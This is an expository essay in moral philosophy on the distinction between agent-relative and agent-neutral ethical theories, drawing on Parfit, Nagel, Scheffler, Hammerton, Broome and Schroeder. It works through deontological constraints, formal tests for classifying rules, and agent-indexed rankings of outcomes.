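# Agent-relative and agent-neutral theories as the basic division in ethics

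## Consequentialism, deontology and the problem of constraints

Philosophers usually divide normative ethics, the study of which acts are right or wrong and why, into two main families of theories. Consequentialists hold that people ought to do whatever would have the best outcome. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person or breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they would have the best outcome. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier argued that the more basic division is between agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same ultimate aim, and agent-relative theories, which give different people different ones. Dreier's argument grows out of a kind of rule that consequentialists have long found hard to accommodate, such as a prohibition on killing that holds even when one killing would prevent several others.

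In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) describes consequentialists as first ranking overall states of affairs from best to worst from an impersonal standpoint, so the ranking is the same for everyone. They then require each agent, in every case, to produce the highest-ranked state of affairs available. This view is act-consequentialism. Scheffler sets aside rule-consequentialists, who rank outcomes in the same impersonal way but judge acts by a code of rules.

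The best-known version of consequentialism is classical utilitarianism, which ranks states of affairs by the total satisfaction they contain. But consequentialists can care about much more than satisfaction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) lists principles on which it is bad if some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, if people do not get what they deserve, or if people suffer deception, coercion or betrayal. Someone who accepted all of these principles would still be a consequentialist, though their theory would be very unlike utilitarianism. So consequentialism's trouble with constraints does not come from caring only about happiness.

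In this literature, the "outcome" of an act is everything that would be the case if the act were done, including the act itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, this broad sense is now standard. It lets a consequentialist hold that a broken promise makes an outcome worse even if no further harm comes of it. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), had already seen the need for a similarly broad notion. He called an act "optimific" if its effects add at least as much value to the world as those of any alternative, and "optimising" if the act and its effects taken together do. An act of self-sacrifice might be optimising without being optimific, if self-sacrifice has some value of its own.

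When the results of an act are uncertain, as they often are, consequentialists rank acts by expected value, weighting each possible result by its probability. In Parfit's example, going West has a one-in-four chance of saving 100 lives and a three-in-four chance of saving 20, so the expected number of lives saved is 25 + 15 = 40. Going East is certain to save 30, which is fewer, so one ought to go West. Scheffler sets this complication aside, and the standard cases about constraints stipulate what each act would lead to.

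Consequentialists derive every deontic verdict (a judgement that an act is required, permitted or wrong) from an evaluative ranking of outcomes as better or worse. Deontologists deny that any impersonal ranking could yield all the right verdicts, mainly because they believe in constraints.

A constraint is a prohibition on a type of act that holds even when one such act would prevent several others of the same type. It need not be absolute. Someone might think it wrong to kill one person to prevent two killings but permissible to do so to save a city. Philosophers have differed over what a constraint limits. Tom Dougherty reports in *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) that Shelly Kagan treats it as a limit on maximising the good, which makes the deontologist look like a consequentialist with added exceptions. Judith Jarvis Thomson, by contrast, denies that there is a property of plain goodness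 to maximise, and grounds the duty to help others in something else, such as the virtue of benevolence. Dougherty therefore applies the word to prohibitions on types of act, whatever the deontologist thinks about the good. On this usage, a theory can depart from maximising without containing a constraint. For example, a theory might hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, unless it produces more than some fixed amount. This theory is odd, but it does not prohibit any type of act.

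### The Mafia case

Dougherty gives a deliberately simple example, Mafia. Gangsters credibly threaten to kill two strangers unless you kill a third. The gangsters will keep their word, and all else is equal (none of the three strangers is about to cure cancer, for instance). A familiar sort of consequentialist concludes that you ought to kill the third stranger, since one death is better than two, while a deontologist who accepts a constraint against killing concludes that you must not.

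The natural reply on the consequentialist's behalf is that killings are worse than mere deaths, and that a ranking which took this into account would come out against killing. That reply works in some cases. Take the example philosophers call Transplant, in which a surgeon can kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. Suppose that each death makes an outcome worse by some amount *d*, and that a death by killing makes it worse by a further amount *k*. The two cases then look like this:

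| Case | Value if you kill | Value if you refuse | Refusing ranks higher when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | −(*d* + *k*) | −5*d* | *k* is more than 4*d* |
| Mafia | −(*d* + *k*) | −2(*d* + *k*) | never |

In Transplant, only cutting involves a killing, so a consequentialist who makes *k* large enough will agree with the deontologist that the surgeon must not cut. In Mafia, there is one killing if the agent kills and two if the agent refuses. The outcome of refusing is therefore exactly twice as bad, whatever the value of *k*, and raising *k* widens the difference and strengthens the consequentialist's case for killing. Holding that no number of natural deaths could outweigh a single killing would rule out cutting in Transplant for any number of patients, but in Mafia the consequentialist would still be weighing one killing against two.

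The same thing happens with milder wrongs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think Abe should keep his promise. But if broken promises are bad in themselves, two are worse than one, so the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise comes higher in the impersonal ranking.

Scheffler is cautious about rejecting consequentialism because it conflicts with constraints. He thinks utilitarianism survives its many critics because it includes one deeply plausible idea, that one may always do what would lead to the best outcome overall. Anyone who accepts a constraint has to give up that idea, and Scheffler finds it surprisingly hard to say what could justify doing so. If killing is so terrible, why refuse to reduce the number of killings? Philippa Foot suggested that constraints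 seem paradoxical because of an assumption that only consequentialists need to make, namely that it always makes sense to compare the value of overall states of affairs. Scheffler replied that the puzzle has a more basic source, because constraints seem to clash with a conception of rationality that people also rely on outside ethics. Roughly, this conception holds that someone with a goal should prefer the option that better achieves it.

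That conception of rationality leaves open what the goal is. Refusing to kill in Mafia defeats the goal of having as few killings as possible, but perfectly achieves the goal of not killing anyone yourself.

### The textbook view

This last thought underlies what Dougherty calls the "Textbook View" of the dispute, which makes two claims. The first is that consequentialists and deontologists disagree about which acts are right and wrong in cases such as Mafia. Dougherty calls this an extensional disagreement. The second is that their verdicts differ because consequentialism is agent-neutral and deontology is agent-relative. The consequentialist gives everyone the single goal of bringing about the impersonally best outcome. The deontologist gives each agent a special concern with what that agent does, so you are to make sure that *you* do not kill, and the gangsters are to make sure that *they*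 do not.

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling wrote in 1992 that this was fast becoming the standard way to draw the distinction, and Dougherty found it still popular nearly twenty years later. It is attractive because it gives one explanation for a whole family of cases and fits the arithmetic above, which left out who committed each killing. But a philosopher could accept one of the two claims without the other, agreeing that the two camps reach different verdicts in Mafia while doubting that agent-relativity explains why. Dougherty rejects both claims, partly because he thinks a deontologist can turn the prohibition into an aim that everyone shares.

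### Common aims and different aims

Most later writers start from Parfit's informal account of agent-relativity. A consequentialist who thinks that deception and coercion make outcomes worse gives all of us two common aims, that there be less deception and less coercion. Because everyone has the same aims, Parfit calls the theory agent-neutral. A theory that instead gives each of us the aim of not coercing others himself is agent-relative, because each person's aim concerns his own conduct and so differs from everyone else's. On this second view, it would be wrong for me to coerce someone even if that would reduce total coercion. Parfit adds that claims of this second kind are not consequentialist, and that most of us accept them.

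The distinction concerns ultimate aims. A utilitarian may well tell parents to look after their own children first, because parents know their children's needs and children do better that way. Parents would then have different immediate aims, but these would all serve one ultimate aim, so the theory would still be agent-neutral. It would be agent-relative if the fact that a child is yours mattered in its own right.

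Constraints are only one source of agent-relativity, and egoism is another. An egoist holds that each person should make his own life go as well as possible, which gives each person a different ultimate aim, but an egoist need not object to killing as such. Thomas Nagel gives an example in *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures delivered in May 1979. If everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest, and some event would benefit Jones and harm Smith, then Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to. Jones and Smith fall under one principle, which anyone can understand and accept from outside, so this is not relativism, the view that moral truth varies with culture or opinion. Christine Korsgaard, explaining Nagel, compares agent-relative reasons to personal property and agent-neutral reasons to common property.

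Some philosophers object that moral rules do not literally give anyone aims. A rule against lying seems to limit how you may pursue your aims rather than add another. Parfit anticipated part of this objection by using "aim" very broadly. If a theory forbids five kinds of act, then in his sense it gives each of us the aim of never acting in those five ways. Matthew Hammerton notes in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (2017) that critics still find such talk metaphorical at best and less precise than they would like, which is why several of them have looked for a formal test in the wording of the rules.

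### Where the terms came from

Broad used the idea in 1942, before it had its present name, in an essay replying to G. E. Moore. Moore had argued in *Principia Ethica* that egoism contradicts itself, since an egoist must hold that each person's good is the sole good. Broad answered that egoists need not hold this. They can agree that your good experiences are exactly as good as mine and deny only that I have a duty to produce yours. He contrasted egoism with "ethical neutralism", the doctrine that everyone ought to aim at the same state of affairs as an ultimate end. For the egoist, he wrote, there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents, and the same is true for the pure altruist, who aims at the good of everyone except himself. Broad thought that none of the three views matched common sense, whose position he called "self-referential altruism", the view that we have duties to benefit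 others and that these are most urgent towards our own parents, children, friends and benefactors.

Hammerton thinks it likely that Nagel and Parfit had read this passage, but does not credit Broad with the full distinction. Broad's neutralism covers only theories on which everyone ought to promote an impersonal good, which is just one way of giving everyone the same aim. Egoism, likewise, is just one of many agent-relative theories. Hammerton's assessment seems fair, even allowing for Broad's remarks on altruism, because Broad asks throughout whose well-being a person ought to promote. He did not apply his contrast to rules such as "do not kill, even to prevent more killings", which are not about whose well-being to promote.

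Nagel drew the distinction in general terms in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), though he applied it to reasons for action, not whole theories. He called the two kinds of reason "subjective" and "objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. If I have reason to ring a friend because it would make someone happy, the reason is objective, and I would have had the same reason if the call made a stranger happy instead. If I have reason to ring because it would make *my friend* happy, the reason is subjective, because a full statement of it has to refer back to me. The labels were unfortunate, since "subjective" suggests something unreal or merely felt.

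Parfit supplied better terms, "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". The encyclopedia dates them to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but they are a few years older. Hammerton traces them to Parfit's *Prudence, Morality, and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a British Academy lecture for 1978 published in the Academy's *Proceedings* for 1979. Nagel was already using them in his lectures of May 1979, in which he acknowledged Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* brought the terms to a wide readership and tied agent-neutrality to consequentialism.

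Elizabeth Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in 1958, in "Modern Moral Philosophy", as a term of abuse for English moral philosophers from Henry Sidgwick onwards. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains her "consequentialism" as the view that it is irrelevant whether a person intends something or not. According to Cremaschi's *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, her complaint was that these philosophers make the worst action acceptable. She objected to their readiness to treat any act, however unjust, as one more item to weigh. By that standard she counted W. D. Ross as a consequentialist but not John Stuart Mill. Philosophers today classify Mill as a consequentialist and treat Ross as a standard example of a deontologist. Her use of the word does not support Dougherty's claim that she introduced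 it to pick out agent-neutral theories like utilitarianism.

The origin of the word "consequentialism" cannot settle how to use it now, and current definitions differ. Scheffler's definition includes an impersonal ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentializing requires only that no alternative to the right act have a higher-ranked outcome, and leaves open what the ranking measures. Egoism then counts as consequentialist, because an egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent. Dreier also favours this wider usage. Daniel Jacobson predicted in 2008 that it would remain idiosyncratic, though he accepted that some agent-relative theories explain what people ought to do by appeal to consequences.

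The choice between these definitions determines whether the theory in the following example counts as a form of consequentialism. Suppose that Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, and that Bert and Carl each give the same special weight to their own promises. Suppose also that each of them ought to bring about the outcome he ranks highest. Abe will then keep his promise, as the deontologist thinks he should, and in doing so he will bring about the best available outcome on his own ranking.

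## What makes a rule agent-relative or agent-neutral

Abe, Bert and Carl have different aims, since each cares most about his own promise. Other cases are harder to sort. Hammerton imagines Lennie, who has often had the chance to kill an innocent person and never has, only because the idea has never appealed to him. Lennie obeys the rule "do not kill innocent people" without ever aiming not to kill, so the division between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules needs a definition that does not depend on what people have in mind.

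A rule's wording does not reliably show whether it is agent-relative or agent-neutral. "Each agent must not kill innocent people" contains no pronoun that refers back to the agent, yet philosophers generally count it as agent-relative. "Each agent must ensure that parents care for their children" contains a pronoun but is agent-neutral, because it gives everyone the same task. Whether a rule tells people to maximise something is also an unreliable test. Egoism tells people to maximise their own good, but it is agent-relative, and a rule that everyone must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader would be agent-neutral without telling anyone to maximise anything.

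### McNaughton and Rawling's test

McNaughton and Rawling (1991), in *Agent-relativity and the doing-happening distinction*, proposed rewriting every moral requirement in one standard form:

(*x*)(*x* must ensure that [ … ])

The opening "(*x*)" is a quantifier, which logicians read as "for every agent *x*". The brackets hold a proposition, something that can be true or false. A rule is agent-relative if the brackets contain an ineliminable *x* that the opening quantifier binds. In other words, the *x* has to stand for the very agent who must obey the rule, and no rewording can get rid of it. All other rules are agent-neutral. Here is how the test sorts three pairs of rules (Hammerton supplied the translations of the last pair, on McNaughton and Rawling's pattern):

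| Rule | Standard form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not kill innocent people | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [*x* does not kill innocent people]) | relative |
| Minimise the killing of innocent people | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [for every *y*, *y* does not kill innocent people]) | neutral |
| Care for your children | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [for every *y*, if *y* is *x*'s child, *x* cares for *y*]) | relative |
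| Ensure that parents care for their children | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [for every *y* and *z*, if *y* is *z*'s child, *z* cares for *y*]) | neutral |
| Maximise your own wellbeing | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [*x* has maximal wellbeing]) | relative |
| Maximise general wellbeing | (*x*)(*x* must ensure that [for every *y*, *y* has maximal wellbeing]) | neutral |

Replacing *x* with names shows why the test matches the idea of common and differing aims. The rule against killing requires Alfred to ensure that Alfred does not kill and Sita to ensure that Sita does not kill, which are two different propositions. The rule about minimising requires both of them to ensure that nobody kills. In the rule about parents, "their" becomes *z*, which stands for parents in general rather than the person obeying the rule. McNaughton and Rawling argued that earlier definitions, by Nagel and by Philip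 Pettit, had wrongly classified this rule as agent-relative.

### Trivial references to the agent

Without the word "ineliminable", every rule would count as agent-relative. One could write the rule about minimising as "*x* must ensure that [*x* ensures that no one kills]", or as "*x* must ensure that [*x* minimises killing]". The *x* in the brackets is unnecessary in both, since the version in the table means the same without it. "Care for your children" can't be rewritten this way, because removing the *x* from the brackets produces a different rule, about parents in general.

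A rule's conditions can also mention agents. McNaughton and Rawling treat "must ensure" as short for "must ensure, to the best of *x*'s abilities, and insofar as there is no weightier conflicting duty". Many philosophers would add that a requirement applies only to people who can meet it. These clauses are outside the brackets, so they don't affect whether the rule is agent-relative or agent-neutral.

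Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, took references to the agent more seriously and argued that they threaten to make all reasons agent-relative. He treats reasons as facts and starts from the idea that every reason is a reason *for* someone. The fact that a stranger is drowning seems to be an agent-neutral reason for any bystander to help, but if nothing in that fact concerns a particular bystander, it is unclear what makes it a reason for her. He adds that people have reason to do only what they are able to do, so a full statement of the bystander's reason would have to mention that she is able to save the stranger. On either argument, the reason refers to the person who has it.

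Parfit had noticed this sense of "agent-relative" in 1984 and set it aside. Two people with a common aim may be in different positions to pursue it, so one may have a reason to act when the other does not, but the aim is still common. Hammerton objects that Rønnow-Rasmussen's usage makes the distinction trivial and misses what separates the two rules in each pair. A more detailed reply draws on Jonathan Dancy's distinction between favourers, which count in favour of an act, and enablers, which make it possible for a favourer to do so. The fact that I promised to do something favours doing it, while my ability to do it is only an enabler. Similarly, the stranger's drowning favours a rescue, but the bystander's ability to help does not. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers this by far the most promising defence of the distinction, though he doubts that it works for what he calls complete reasons, which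 consist of all the relevant facts together. He grants that his challenge does not affect McNaughton and Rawling's way of drawing the distinction, so a classification of theories that starts from rules can set the challenge aside.

### Hammerton's revisions

A different weakness of the test is that "ensure" mistranslates many rules. Hammerton's example is an assassin, Lee, who fires at the President and misses only because the President happens to turn his head. Lee has not killed the President, but he did not ensure that he wouldn't kill him. So "do not kill" and "ensure that you do not kill" are different rules, and Lee breaks only the second. Similarly, people alive today have not killed Napoleon, but they did nothing to ensure this. Hammerton argues that even if a good moral theory would prefer the "ensure" version, a definition should not take sides, because it has to classify theories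 of both kinds.

Rules about minimising raise another problem. Clark Kent devotes his life to preventing killings. When villains strike in two places at once, he goes where he can prevent more killings. He obeys the rule "minimise killing", yet he has not ensured that no one kills. The clause "to the best of *x*'s abilities" excuses him for the killings he could not prevent, but it does not make clear which place he should go to, as the original rule does. McNaughton and Rawling could read the clause as an instruction to get as close to the goal as possible. But the clause attaches to every rule, so "do not kill" would then mean "keep your own killings to a minimum", and would require you to kill one person today if you would otherwise kill two tomorrow. Hammerton takes this last point from John Skorupski, another critic of the test.

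Hammerton solves this by keeping the brackets and varying the verb. For prohibitions he uses "act such that", which means roughly that what the agent does or omits is consistent with the proposition being true. Lee tried to kill the President and failed, so he did act such that he did not kill the President, and all of us act such that we do not kill Napoleon. "Make it the case that" would work for Lee but not for Napoleon, since nothing we do now affects whether we killed him. For the rule about minimising, Hammerton uses a verb that allows for degrees: *x* must come as close as *x* can to bringing it about that [as few innocent people as possible are killed]. This wording sends Clark to the right place. All six rules in the table keep their classification.

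Letting the verb vary leaves a loophole. Someone could write the constraint against killing as "*x* must avoid bringing it about, by *x*'s own killing, that [an innocent person dies]". The brackets contain no *x*, so the constraint would count as agent-neutral. To close the loophole, everything the rule is about has to go inside the brackets, including who does the killing. The verb should express only what the agent is to do about it.

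Jamie Buckland argues in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions* (2021) that the revised test is circular. He points out that "bring it about that [there are minimal murders]" and "act such that [*x* minimises murders]" are equivalent, and claims that Hammerton can dismiss the *x* in the second only by assuming that constraints rest on each agent's special responsibility for his own acts. This seems wrong, because the equivalence itself shows that the *x* adds nothing, without any theory of responsibility. The *x* in "do not kill" also cannot be removed, however the rule is justified. A philosopher who bases the prohibition on the inviolability of victims still requires Alfred not to kill and Sita not to kill. But Buckland is right that a good deal depends on putting the agent's own act inside the brackets, and philosophers who define the distinction as it applies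 to reasons have disagreed about the same thing.

### Reasons to act and reasons to promote

Skorupski defined the distinction in terms of reasons to *do* things. In his definition, when every agent has a reason to do any act open to him that fits some description, such as "keeps a promise", that reason is agent-neutral if the description does not refer to the agent who has the reason. Nagel's 1970 definition was much the same, except that it dealt with reasons to *promote* events, and counted doing an act as one way of promoting it.

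John Broome (1995), in *Skorupski on agent-neutrality*, argued that Nagel's definition was better than Skorupski's. The description "benefits whoever does it" doesn't refer to a particular agent, so Skorupski has to say that it gives people an agent-neutral reason to act, even though the reason is an egoist's. On Nagel's definition, the same description gives everyone a reason to promote any act that benefits the person who does it, including other people's acts, and that reason is agent-neutral.

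Broome then asked whether a reason to do something could ever be common to everyone. If my singing and your singing are different acts, only I can do mine, so nobody else can have a reason to do it. If they count as one act, singing, we can both have a reason to do it, but we still may not share an aim. Broome imagined a single chocolate on a table. Each of us has the same reason to eat it, because eating it benefits the eater, so our aims conflict.

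The disagreement matters for constraints because of cases like promising. Skorupski held that the principle "keep promises" is agent-neutral, since the predicate "is the keeping of a promise" does not mention the agent. Broome answered that when I am about to break a promise, this principle gives a reason only to me, whereas "maximise the keeping of promises" gives everyone a reason to try to make sure I keep it. He noted that McNaughton and Rawling's talk of ensuring the truth of a proposition has the same effect as Nagel's talk of promoting.

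In *Neutral versus Relative* (1996), Skorupski replied that Broome had treated the two definitions differently. If the description in Skorupski's definition concerns whoever *does* the act, he argued, the one in Nagel's should concern whoever *promotes* it. "Benefits whoever promotes it" also does not refer to a particular agent, and it is just as egoistic, so Nagel's definition would fail in the same way. Skorupski also said he did not know what promoting an action was.

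The exchange stalled there until Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, traced the trouble to an ambiguity in Broome's description. An egoist's reason for eating the chocolate is that it would benefit *him*. Stated in full, this reason refers to the agent, so Skorupski's definition correctly makes it agent-relative. But the description could also mean that eating the chocolate would benefit some person, and that this gives everyone a reason to promote that person's eating it. The word "promote" is needed because your reason to eat the chocolate might give me a reason to pass it to you, but hardly a reason to eat it myself. Nagel had wanted reasons of this kind to show that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart, an argument he later gave up. A utilitarian's reasons don't need to be restated this way, since they are already agent-neutral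 reasons to do whatever produces the most utility. Buckland concludes that Skorupski was right to work with reasons to act.

Buckland discusses two reasons that refer to the agent, *x*. The first is that an act is *x*'s killing of an innocent person, which is a reason for *x* not to do it. The reference to *x* can be removed without loss, because *x* cannot do anyone else's killing. The second is that *y* is *x*'s child, which is a reason for *x* to care for *y*. Here the reference to *x* has to stay. Buckland therefore holds that duties to one's own children and duties to keep one's own promises are agent-relative, while the constraint against killing is agent-neutral.

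On this definition, "do not kill" and "minimise killing" both give agent-neutral reasons, although they lead to opposite verdicts in Mafia. Buckland accepts this because he thinks they differ only as deontology differs from utilitarianism. But the reference to *x* disappears only because the word "do" already specifies whose killing is at issue. The definition can also classify similar prohibitions inconsistently. Buckland reports that Skorupski once counted the reason not to lie as agent-neutral and later as agent-relative, on the ground that to lie is to say what *one* believes to be false. It would be odd if the definition of a lie put the constraints against lying and killing on opposite sides of the basic division in ethics.

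Michael Ridge, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the distinction, agrees with Buckland that the reason not to assault people is agent-neutral. But he says it is not "essentially shared", because my reason not to assault anyone need not give other people a reason to stop me. He criticises Dreier, along with McNaughton and Rawling, for conflating being agent-neutral with being essentially shared. His objection is largely about labels, since a division between theories that give everyone the same ultimate aim and theories that do not has to separate "do not kill" from "minimise killing", and Parfit used "agent-neutral" to mark that division.

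Ridge's other, stronger objection is that Nagel, by defining agent-neutrality in terms of promoting, assumes that every reason is a reason to bring something about. T. M. Scanlon and others reject that assumption. Hammerton's version of the rule test avoids it, because "Act such that you do not kill" need not require anyone to promote anything. This makes the test a better basis for classifying theories than either definition in terms of reasons, provided that the agent's own act goes inside the brackets.

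### From rules to theories

Hammerton extends the test to whole theories by looking at their rules. A theory is agent-neutral if all of its rules are agent-neutral, and agent-relative if at least one is agent-relative. Classical utilitarianism is agent-neutral because its only rule, to maximise total happiness, is agent-neutral. Deontological theories usually include an agent-neutral duty to help others, but one constraint is enough to make them agent-relative. Hammerton does not call such theories hybrids because nearly everyone expects a plausible theory to contain some agent-neutral rules, while philosophers disagree about whether it should contain any agent-relative ones. The agent-relative class is therefore very mixed, and includes both egoism and a version of utilitarianism whose only addition is a duty to care for one's own children.

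Permissions work similarly, though they need a slightly different formula. Suppose a theory requires everyone to maximise general wellbeing, but excuses an agent when doing so would seriously damage her own projects. This permission is agent-relative, because whose projects matter depends on who is acting. An excuse that applied whenever the Supreme Leader's projects would suffer would be agent-neutral. Likewise, a permission not to maximise wellbeing when this would require *you* to kill an innocent person is agent-relative, while a permission not to maximise it when this would result in anyone's killing an innocent person is agent-neutral.

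Utilitarians who tell people to maximise *expected* happiness are harder to classify. Ridge points out that the expectations are presumably the agent's own, so her reasons seem to refer back to her non-trivially. That would make a familiar form of consequentialism agent-relative. The test for rules allows a better answer, because the agent's evidence can go outside the brackets along with her abilities: *x* must do the best *x* can, on *x*'s evidence, to bring it about that [total happiness is as great as possible]. Two utilitarians with different evidence may then act differently, and may even get in each other's way, but they still have the same ultimate aim.

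## How a constraint becomes a ranking of outcomes indexed to the agent

Consequentialists start from a ranking of outcomes, not from rules such as "do not murder". To *consequentialize* a theory is to build a ranking for which "bring about the top-ranked outcome" yields the theory's own verdicts. In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, Mark Schroeder (2007) shows what this involves for a constraint against murder. Suppose Franz can prevent Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. Hans might face the same choice about Franz and Jens, and Jens about Franz and Hans. Someone who accepts the constraint thinks that each of them must refuse to murder.

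### Why one ranking is not enough

A consequentialist can, it seems, handle Franz's choice on its own by holding that a murder by Franz is worse than a murder by Hans and a murder by Jens put together, so that Franz would bring about the better outcome by refusing. But then Hans ought to murder if that would stop Franz from murdering, and Schroeder adds that Hans and Jens ought *both* to murder if that would stop him. Hardly anyone who accepts the constraint believes this. Schroeder chose Franz's name arbitrarily, and the constraint applies to all three men alike.

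Treating them alike leads to a contradiction. Let the positive numbers *f*, *h* and *j* stand for how bad a murder by Franz, Hans or Jens is, and suppose that badness simply adds up, so that a murder by Hans and a murder by Jens are together as bad as *h* + *j*. The three constraints then require the following:

- Franz must not murder to stop Hans and Jens, so *f* > *h* + *j*.
- Hans must not murder to stop Franz and Jens, so *h* > *f* + *j*.
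- Jens must not murder to stop Franz and Hans, so *j* > *f* + *h*.

Adding the three inequalities gives *f* + *h* + *j* > 2(*f* + *h* + *j*), which is impossible because no positive number is greater than twice itself. Any two of the constraints also conflict. For example, adding the first two inequalities and cancelling *f* + *h* leaves 0 > 2*j*, which is false because *j* is positive.

This derivation assumes additivity, meaning that two murders together are exactly as bad as the sum of each taken separately. It would be enough to assume that an extra murder always makes an outcome worse. Because of Franz's constraint, the outcome in which only Franz murders has to be worse than the one in which Hans and Jens both murder. The outcome in which Hans and Jens both murder is worse than the one in which only Hans does, since it contains one more murder. Because of Hans's constraint, the outcome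 in which only Hans murders has to be worse than the one in which Franz and Jens both murder, which is worse than the one in which only Franz does. So the outcome in which only Franz murders would be worse than itself.

Both versions of the argument also assume that a murder by Franz is equally bad whatever his reason for committing it. Cullity (2015) points out in *Neutral and Relative Value* that we could drop this assumption and keep a ranking shared by everyone, if we count a murder committed to prevent two others as more than twice as bad as an ordinary murder. Most philosophers who consequentialize constraints have instead given up the shared ranking.

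### One ranking for each agent

They propose accepting all three judgements about Franz, Hans and Jens but making each relative to a different person. A murder by Franz is worse *relative to Franz* than murders by Hans and Jens together, and likewise for each of the other two men. Each man now needs his own set of three numbers. No number appears in more than one man's inequality, so adding the inequalities together no longer produces a contradiction.

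Suppose, for example, that on each man's ranking his own murder counts 10 and anyone else's counts 1. The table gives the total badness of each outcome on each ranking:

| Who murders | Franz's ranking | Hans's ranking | Jens's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz alone | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hans and Jens | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Hans alone | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Franz and Jens | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Jens alone | 1 | 1 | 10 |
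| Franz and Hans | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Franz chooses between the outcomes in the top two rows. On his own ranking, murdering has a badness of 10 and refusing has a badness of 2, so he refuses. Hans chooses between the next two rows and Jens between the last two, and the scores on their own rankings are the same. All three obey the constraint, and each brings about the outcome that is less bad on his own ranking.

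The rankings still differ. If Franz refuses, Hans and Jens each commit a murder, which scores 11 on Jens's ranking, whereas a murder by Franz would have scored only 1. Jens can think this outcome is worse from his own position and still agree that Franz was right to refuse, as Hammerton (2020) explains in *Relativized Rankings*. On the standard understanding, each agent accepts that everyone else's ranking is correct for that person, and judges an act by the ranking of whoever performs it. Only the evaluation of outcomes is relative, and an act's deontic status is the same for everyone.

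The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced such rankings in "Rights and Agency" (1982). Regan's reply, *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983), describes the idea in terms of an objective function, a formula that scores states of affairs. A morality is evaluator-neutral if it gives everyone the same function to maximise, and evaluator-relative if it gives different people different ones. Sen supported the idea by analogy with Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. In a 1983 article he asked why a state of affairs should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, as Desdemona's husband, lover and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. Regan found the Everest analogy unpersuasive, but he did not dispute that a theory could coherently give different people different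 functions. He also noted that Sen discussed such theories with apparent favour without recommending one.

Regan considered whether such theories break the requirement that moral judgements be universalizable, roughly that people in the same circumstances ought to do the same thing. He imagined two fathers, each of whom must give extra weight to his own child's welfare. If they have to choose between helping Tommy and helping John, Tommy's father must help Tommy and John's father must help John, but both must do the same thing under the description "help your own child". The formal apparatus doesn't guarantee that there will be a shared description of this kind. A theory could assign one man a love of wilderness and his neighbour a love of energy-intensive activities for no reason, and Regan thinks that universalizability would rule it out. The rankings in the table pass because one formula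 generates all three. Relative to any agent, a murder that agent commits counts 10 and a murder anyone else commits counts 1.

The same device works for duties to particular people. In Hammerton's example, a snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two other children, and Kimbo has one dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it, while the other two need half each and have parents ready to give it to them. Many people think Kimbo should save his daughter, even though two parents would then fail to save their children instead of one. A ranking can match this judgment if it counts Kimbo's neglect of his own child as 3 units of badness and each other parent's neglect as 1. Saving his daughter then ranks higher, because it results in 2 units of badness, while saving the other two children results in 3.

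An agent-relative ranking can give special weight to something other than the agent's own acts. Hammerton compares his mother's drowning with the drowning of an equally worthy stranger. It seems he ought to rank his mother's death as worse, while someone with no tie to either ought to rank the two deaths as equally bad, even though neither Hammerton nor this other person acts in either outcome.

### How much the constraint can bear

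The weight of 10 sets the strength of the constraint. If Franz could prevent *n* murders by other people, refusing would score *n* and murdering would score 10. He must refuse if *n* is below 10, may do either if it is 10, and must murder if it is 11 or more. This is a threshold constraint, and raising the weight raises the threshold. Schroeder allows that Franz perhaps should murder to prevent a million murders, and anyone who agrees can pick a weight below a million.

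An absolute constraint holds however many murders are at stake. No finite weight on Franz's own murders can produce such a constraint, because enough murders by other people would always outweigh one of his. It requires what philosophers call lexical priority: Franz ranks outcomes first by how many murders he commits himself, and considers other people's murders only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match. He must not murder to prevent a million murders, but he still has reason to prevent even one if he can do so without murdering anyone.

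### Ranked higher for an agent and good for an agent

An outcome can rank higher relative to Franz without being better for Franz. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them would turn the theory into egoism. In a case of Hammerton's, a murderer will kill Azra and another innocent person unless Azra kills a third. Killing is better *for Azra*, since she survives. But on the weights used above, her killing scores 10 for badness and the two murders score 2, so refusing ranks higher *relative to Azra*, even though she will die. If "ranked higher" meant "in her interest", the ranking would give the wrong verdict when morality demands a sacrifice. Schroeder makes the same point about promises and family ties, which can require people to do what is worse for themselves.

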